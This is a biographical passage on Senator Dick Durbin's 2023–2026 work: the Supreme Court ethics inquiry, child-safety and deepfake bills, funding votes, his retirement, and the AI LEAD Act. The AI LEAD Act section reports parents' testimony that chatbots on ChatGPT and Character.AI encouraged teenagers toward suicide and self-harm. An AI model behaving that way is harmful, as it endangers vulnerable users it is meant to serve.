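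In 2012 Durbin had first urged Chief Justice John Roberts to adopt an enforceable code of conduct. In April 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that Justice Clarence Thomas had for years accepted luxury trips from Harlan Crow, a Texas real estate developer and Republican donor, without disclosing them. Durbin invited Roberts to testify, but Roberts declined, and the committee held a hearing without him in May. Durbin also wrote to Crow and five other men to ask about gifts and private access to the justices. One of the men was Leonard Leo, a conservative legal activist who had helped Trump choose his Supreme Court nominees.

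In July 2023 the committee's Democrats approved a bill by Whitehouse that would give Supreme Court justices a binding code of conduct, create a way to investigate complaints, and require them to explain publicly why they did or did not withdraw from a case. That November the Court announced its own code, with no means of enforcing it. When Durbin asked the full Senate to pass Whitehouse's bill in June 2024, Republicans blocked it.

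Progressives complained that Durbin wrote letters when he should have been issuing subpoenas. He did not ask the committee to authorize any until November 30, 2023, after Crow and Leo had refused to provide all that he wanted. He said he lacked a majority for a subpoena while Feinstein was ill, but that explains the delay only until May. His stronger explanation was that enforcing a Senate subpoena in court would in practice have required 60 votes on the floor, and he had no prospect of winning nine or more Republican votes.

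Republicans objected to the inquiry, saying that Democrats wanted to discredit a Court whose rulings they disliked, that Congress had no business writing ethics rules for a separate branch, and that the subpoenas would harass private citizens. They walked out of the November meeting, and Democrats authorized the subpoenas without them. Durbin replied that the committee could not write a good disclosure law without knowing how gifts led to private access. The constitutional objection seems too broad, since Congress already requires justices to disclose their finances and most gifts, but a system for investigating justices raises harder questions than disclosure does. The complaint about motive has some merit because all six men had ties to conservative justices or causes, though the press reports that prompted the inquiry were also about conservative justices.

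Leo refused to comply with his subpoena. After negotiations, Crow handed over records that revealed more flights Thomas had taken. The inquiry ended after 20 months with a report in December 2024, *An Investigation of the Ethics Challenge at the Supreme Court*. Its new findings included two trips that Thomas took in 2021 at Crow's expense, both by private jet and one also by yacht. Thomas had said earlier that colleagues advised him that he did not have to report such hospitality from a friend. Congress passed no ethics law for the Court. The inquiry may have helped prompt the Court to adopt its own code, but the press coverage would have put pressure on the justices anyway.

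### Bringing in the technology companies

The Republicans who walked out over Leo voted with Durbin on child safety. In September 2021, Simone Biles and three other gymnasts told the committee how the FBI had mishandled reports that Larry Nassar, the national team's doctor, was sexually abusing athletes. Durbin and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then introduced a bill to remove the time limit on federal lawsuits by people sexually abused as children. It became law in 2022.

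Section 230 was another obstacle for victims who wanted to sue a website. The 1996 provision shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Durbin argued that it left companies with too little reason to protect children. Platforms that failed to do so "should be held liable in civil actions," he said in a March 2023 statement (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2023).

The scale of child sexual exploitation helped Durbin win support. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that runs a national tip line, received about 416,000 reports of it in 2012 and more than 32 million in 2022. Those figures exaggerate the growth in abuse because companies got better at detecting abuse images and often report the same image many times. But the number of victims identified in such images also rose, from 2,172 in 2009 to more than 21,000 in 2022.

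On January 31, 2024, Durbin brought the heads of Discord, Meta, Snap, TikTok and X before the committee. The heads of Discord, Snap and X came only under subpoena. Parents sat behind them with photographs of children who had died or been harmed after contacts made online. At Hawley's urging, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg turned to the parents and apologized. Linda Yaccarino of X endorsed the STOP CSAM Act, Durbin's main child safety bill. The committee had by then unanimously approved five child safety bills, but only one, the REPORT Act, became law that year. Signed in May, it strengthened the rules for reporting abuse to the tip line.

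### The STOP CSAM Act

Durbin's bill on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would let victims sue the companies that carry it. Hawley, who had criticized Jackson in 2022, became his Republican partner on the bill. In the version that Grassley and Durbin (2026) drafted as an amendment to the annual defense bill, a victim could sue a platform that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosted the material, or that promoted or aided certain child sex crimes. Recklessly means, roughly, ignoring a known and serious risk. A victim who won would recover either her actual losses or $300,000, plus legal costs, and the court could add punitive damages. There would be no time limit for suing, and Section 230 would not protect the company.

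Suppose a woman finds pictures of her childhood abuse on a file-sharing site and reports them. If a large company runs the site and leaves the pictures up for a month, she has a strong case. If the company removes them promptly, and no later than 48 hours after learning of them, it has a defense against a claim that it acted knowingly or recklessly.

The dispute is mostly about services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. In a June 2025 letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), 22 civil liberties and privacy groups warned that a court might consider it reckless merely to offer such a service, since some users will send illegal images over it. They said companies would then weaken or drop encryption to avoid lawsuits, which would expose journalists' sources, doctors' patients and people hiding from violent partners.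 The groups wanted the law to cover only companies that knew about each image, and said an earlier version had protected privacy better.

Under the bill, encryption cannot be an "independent basis" for liability, and in some cases a company can defend itself by proving that encryption made it technologically impossible to comply. The groups considered these safeguards inadequate because a victim's lawyers could still use a company's encryption as evidence alongside other facts, and the company would have to prove impossibility at trial, after paying for most of a lawsuit.

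Durbin replied at a March 2025 hearing that the bill would increase privacy by helping victims keep the images and their own identities out of public court records, even after they grew up. Privacy Daily's *Durbin Claims CSAM Bill Bolsters Privacy, Despite Encryption Concerns* (2025) reported his reply alongside objections from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. He was right about the court records, but the groups were worried about the privacy of everyone else's messages. The bill's safeguards address that concern better than his reply did. A company that had merely offered encryption would probably win its case, but a small one might not be able to afford the trial.

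The committee approved the bill unanimously in May 2023 and again in June 2025. That December, Durbin asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. He told the story of James Woods, a 17-year-old from Ohio who killed himself after blackmailers threatened him on Instagram for 19 hours. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, objected, according to *Durbin Calls On Congress To Pass His Bill* (2025), from Durbin's office.

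Durbin and Hawley then turned to the annual defense bill. In July 2026 Hawley got the STOP CSAM Act into a package of changes to the Senate version, his office announced in *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill that month over Trump's handling of the war with Iran, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). In November Durbin urged Congress to pass it "in the closing days" of the session, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. On December 4 the EFF's Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week’s Defense Vote*, expected a vote the following week on a final text that might include the STOP CSAM Act.

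### The DEFIANCE Act

Durbin's other bill for victims, the DEFIANCE Act, deals with sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos now usually made with AI. It would let the person shown sue anyone who knowingly made or shared such an image without consent, who asked for and received it, or who kept it intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue from the day they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026).

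Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked the bill in June 2024. She said it was so broad that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent the next month, but the House did not act before the session ended.

Privacy groups have been much more supportive of the DEFIANCE Act than of the STOP CSAM Act. CDT endorsed it in 2024, and Fight for the Future, which also signed the letter against the STOP CSAM Act, is campaigning for it. The bill targets people who make and spread the images, so it gives companies little reason to read private messages. That focus also makes it less useful to victims, who may never learn who made an image or may find that the person cannot pay them.

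Durbin and his allies reintroduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, again by unanimous consent. According to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026), the television personality Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol in November to ask for a House vote. The House had not voted by December 2. If it adjourns without voting, supporters will have to start over in the new Congress, after Durbin has left.

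### The 2023 hearings on AI

As chair of the full committee, Durbin attended a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI regulation on May 16, 2023, though he was not a member of the subcommittee. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the senators to regulate his industry. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the senators to "plead with us to regulate them," according to HealthExec's *Heard on Capitol Hill*. The law firm Pillsbury listed him among the senators who supported the idea of a federal agency for AI.

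By June he was putting more emphasis on the courts. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he wanted an "accountability regime for AI" that could include federal and state civil liability when AI tools cause harm. At a hearing on AI and human rights that month, he began with the committee's five child safety bills and then questioned Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of CDT, about the STOP CSAM Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witness During Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. He was treating AI companies much as he had treated social media companies, expecting them to take more care if the people they harmed could sue. Two years later he and Hawley applied that idea to AI developers in the AI LEAD Act.

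## Ranking member, the AI liability bill and retirement, 2025–2026

Republicans won a 53–47 Senate majority in the 2024 elections and took control in January 2025. Chuck Grassley became chair of the Judiciary Committee and Durbin its ranking member.

A ranking member has his own staff and speaks right after the chair at hearings. He can invite some witnesses and, like any committee member, delay a vote on a nominee by a week. He cannot schedule a hearing or keep a nominee off the agenda, and he cannot issue a subpoena without help from the majority. If he writes to the attorney general and gets no answer, he can do little except complain in public. Republicans held 12 of the committee's 22 seats, so Durbin could stop a nominee there only if all ten Democrats and at least one Republican voted no.

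In the summer of 2025, Durbin tried to block Trump's nomination of Emil Bove, a Justice Department official and Trump's former defense lawyer, to a federal appeals court. Erez Reuveni, a lawyer the department had fired, said Bove had told colleagues they might have to defy court orders that got in the way of deportations. Bove denied advising anyone to disobey a court. Durbin published e-mails and text messages from Reuveni, and Democrats asked Grassley to let Reuveni testify. Grassley went ahead with the vote. The Democrats walked out, as Republicans had done over the Leo subpoena in 2023, and the remaining members approved Bove. The Senate confirmed him in July by 50 to 49.

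Durbin had no more success with Attorney General Pam Bondi at an oversight hearing on October 7, 2025. As troops headed to Chicago, he asked whether the White House had consulted her before sending the National Guard to American cities. Bondi refused to discuss internal conversations and told him she wished he loved Chicago as much as he hated Trump. A chair could have sought a subpoena, but Durbin's experience with Leo suggests that one might not have helped much.

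### The last round of judges

Democrats won back the Senate in November 2026, and Republicans hurried to confirm Trump's remaining judicial nominees before losing control in January. On November 10, a week after the election, the Judiciary Committee sent four trial court nominees to the Senate floor. Durbin and the other Democrats opposed three of them. All four had declined to say that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, according to McNeil's *Judiciary Committee advances four of Trump's lifetime judicial nominees to the Senate* (2026), a newsletter hostile to Trump's nominees.

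Durbin and three other Democrats nevertheless voted for the fourth, Kyle Reardon of Alaska. McNeil called their support inexplicable, but the vote suggests that Durbin was not opposing every nominee who came up after the election.

Democrats also warned that Republicans would regret breaking the Senate's norms, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Republicans scramble to push through Trump's extreme judicial nominees*. But on December 1 the White House urged Republican senators to "confirm all judges", according to McNeil's *Leave no nominee behind* (2026).

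Democrats are in a poor position to object to the timing alone, because they kept confirming Biden's judges after losing the 2024 election. The newsletter's complaint about shortened vetting is more serious, because judges keep the job for life even if the committee missed something in their record.

### The March vote and the decision to retire

Democrats were angrier with Durbin over government funding than over judges. In March 2025 Republicans brought up a bill to fund the government through September. Many Democrats wanted to block it, even if that caused a shutdown, because Trump and his adviser Elon Musk were firing federal workers and withholding money that Congress had approved. Democrats had few other ways to pressure the president.

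Schumer, Durbin and eight other members of the Democratic caucus voted with Republicans to end debate on the fiscal year 2025 continuing resolution, giving the motion 62 votes when it needed 60. The bill then passed 54 to 46, with only two of the ten in favor, according to ASAHP's *Congress Passes FY 25 Government Funding Continuing Resolution*. Durbin voted against the bill he had helped advance, but his vote did not affect the outcome because passage required only a simple majority.

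In *Durbin Statement On The Continuing Resolution*, Durbin said he liked "very little" in the bill but "even less" about shutting down the government. He argued that a shutdown would add to the disorder that the firings and frozen funds had already caused. Critics thought he and Schumer had given up their party's best chance to bargain for nothing in return.

Durbin announced on April 23, less than six weeks later, that he would not run again. "I truly love the job of being a United States Senator," he said in a video. "But in my heart, I know it's time to pass the torch." *Durbin Announces He Will Not Seek Re-Election in 2026*, from his office, gives no more specific reason. He was 80, and would have been 82 at the start of another term and 88 at the end. Age had been a sensitive subject among Democrats since July 2024, when Biden, then 81, ended his re-election campaign.

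The March vote had strengthened calls for younger and more combative leaders, and Durbin's departure was expected to strengthen them further, according to MPR News' *Sen. Dick Durbin, a top Senate Democrat, says he will not seek*. But Democrats had speculated privately for months that he would step aside, so the vote probably did not decide whether he would retire. Three other Senate Democrats had already announced they would not run in 2026, and one of them, Tina Smith of Minnesota, was only in her sixties.

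### The November vote

Durbin had refused to block government funding in March, but in the fall Democrats would not vote for it unless Republicans extended subsidies for health insurance bought under the Affordable Care Act. The shutdown began on October 1 and lasted longer than any before it. In Illinois, about 2 million people did not know whether they would get their November food benefits, according to IPM Newsroom's *Key Illinois Democrats at odds with Durbin over shutdown vote*.

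On November 9, Durbin and seven other members of the Democratic caucus voted with Republicans to move a funding deal forward. The vote was 60 to 40, so this time all eight were needed. The deal funded most of the government until January 30, 2026, and food benefits through September of that year. Durbin's office said in *Durbin Statement On The Continuing Resolution And "Minibus" Spending Bills* (2025) that the deal also reversed the mass firings of federal workers since the shutdown began. Democrats got only the promise of a Senate vote on the insurance subsidies.

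Tammy Duckworth, the other Illinois senator, voted no. In *Duckworth Votes Against Funding Bill That Does Nothing to Prevent Health Care* (2025), a statement from her office, she said she would not give up the fight for a "vague promise from the least trustworthy Republican party in our nation's history." Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who was running for Durbin's seat, recalled more than 50 attempts to repeal the health law in Trump's first term and said he could not believe that Trump would now strengthen it. Governor JB Pritzker also criticized the deal. Democrats had just done well in elections around the country, and some thought the eight had wasted that momentum, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

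Durbin's position as whip made his vote harder to forgive. Some suspected Schumer had quietly arranged it. Durbin denied this and said Schumer had asked him to change his mind. "He was not happy with my decision," he told reporters, as quoted by NPR Illinois (2025). None of the eight faced voters in 2026, because Durbin and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire were retiring and the other six seats were not up for election until 2028 or 2030.

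Durbin defended himself on the Senate floor the next day. He said he shared his critics' opinion of the administration but could not accept a strategy that "wages political battle at the expense of my neighbors' paycheck", Pearson reported in the Chicago Tribune. He had made much the same case in March, but this time people had gone weeks without pay.

The critics were right about the promise. The Senate held its vote in December 2025, and the proposal to extend the subsidies fell short of the 60 votes it needed. It is much less certain that Democrats could have won the extension by holding out, since Republicans had made no concessions on it in 40 days. Durbin could point to wages and food benefits that people received immediately, but he had to weigh them against higher insurance premiums, which might have risen anyway.

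### The AI LEAD Act

Between the two funding votes, Durbin wrote his first bill about AI systems in general. It grew out of his work with Hawley on child safety. On September 16, 2025, a Judiciary subcommittee with Hawley as chair and Durbin as ranking member heard from three parents who had sued AI companies. Matthew Raine's son Adam, 16, had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer, 14, had killed himself after sexual role play with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said the same app had encouraged her son to hurt himself. The company had argued that a contract her son accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100.

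Durbin compared the industry to the tobacco companies he had fought in the 1980s. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), he said the quickest solution was to give victims a day in court: "as a former trial lawyer, that gets their attention in a hurry."

He and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act two weeks later. It would apply products liability to AI, so that people harmed by a defective system could sue its developer as they could sue a carmaker. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all bring cases in federal court. They could win by proving any of the following:

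- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It failed to give adequate warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken every possible care.

Parents suing over careless design would usually have to show that a safer design was available, such as one that ended a conversation about suicide and gave a crisis line number. A business that used another company's system would normally be liable only if it had substantially changed or deliberately misused the system. A contract could not unreasonably limit liability, which would probably rule out the $100 cap.

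Durbin argued that the prospect of lawsuits would make companies design for safety from the start. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* objected that developers would spend time and money on precautions instead of on keeping America's lead in AI. The sponsors reply in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* that the bill prescribes no particular steps and leaves companies free to innovate. That is true, but a company would still have to guess what a jury might later consider reasonable. The bill's definition of AI is also broad enough to cover a good deal of ordinary software.

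Senators Peter Welch of Vermont and Angus King of Maine also signed on to the bill in March 2026, according to PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*. It was still in committee on August 3, when Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it as introduced. Unless it passes, it will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Hawley could reintroduce it without Durbin. He has already partnered with another Democrat, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, on a bill that would make AI companies liable for hacking by their systems, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

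### Handing over

Illinois elected Juliana Stratton, a Democrat, to Durbin's seat in November 2026. She is the state's lieutenant governor, an office Paul Simon held when he hired Durbin in 1969 and Durbin sought unsuccessfully in 1978. Brian Schatz of Hawaii will succeed Durbin as whip. Like Durbin, Schatz voted to let the March 2025 funding bill through, but he was not among the eight Democratic caucus members who voted to end the shutdown that November.

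If Durbin had stayed, he could have expected to lead the Judiciary Committee again. "It hurts," he told IPM News a few days after the election. "I wish, with this majority, that I could be chairman of the Judiciary again." He added that it was time to step aside for a new generation. When he decided in April 2025 to retire, Democrats needed four more seats for a majority and had several of their own to defend, so he had little reason to expect he was giving up the chair.

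He seems to regret the failure of the DREAM Act more. He told Roll Call in September that leaving without a law to protect the Dreamers was "painful, really painful", and that he did not want them to feel he was abandoning them. When asked about Trump's mass deportations, he picked up his mother's framed naturalization certificate, which he keeps at his desk as a reminder of who he is. The bill also lost its best-known Republican supporter when Lindsey Graham, a friend who had worked on it with Durbin for years, died unexpectedly in 2026.

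Durbin will tie the record for longest-serving senator from Illinois when he completes his fifth full term on January 3. Shelby Cullom, a Republican, also served five full terms, from March 1883 to March 1913, so each man will have served exactly 30 years. IPM News reports the tie, but CBS News' *Sen. Dick Durbin looks back on career ahead of retirement* gives Durbin the record outright. Durbin's office calls him the "longest serving, popularly elected" senator from Illinois, which is correct because the state legislature chose Cullom, before the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913 gave voters in every state the right to elect senators.

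In May 2026 the Illinois legislature met in joint session to honor Durbin, in the building where he had started as parliamentarian. He said he would most miss the chance to help as many people as he could in office, according to *Durbin Gives Special Address To Joint Session Of The Illinois General Assembly* (2026), from his office. He has not announced a new job, but in the Roll Call interview he mentioned "a couple offers that are interesting", connected with universities.
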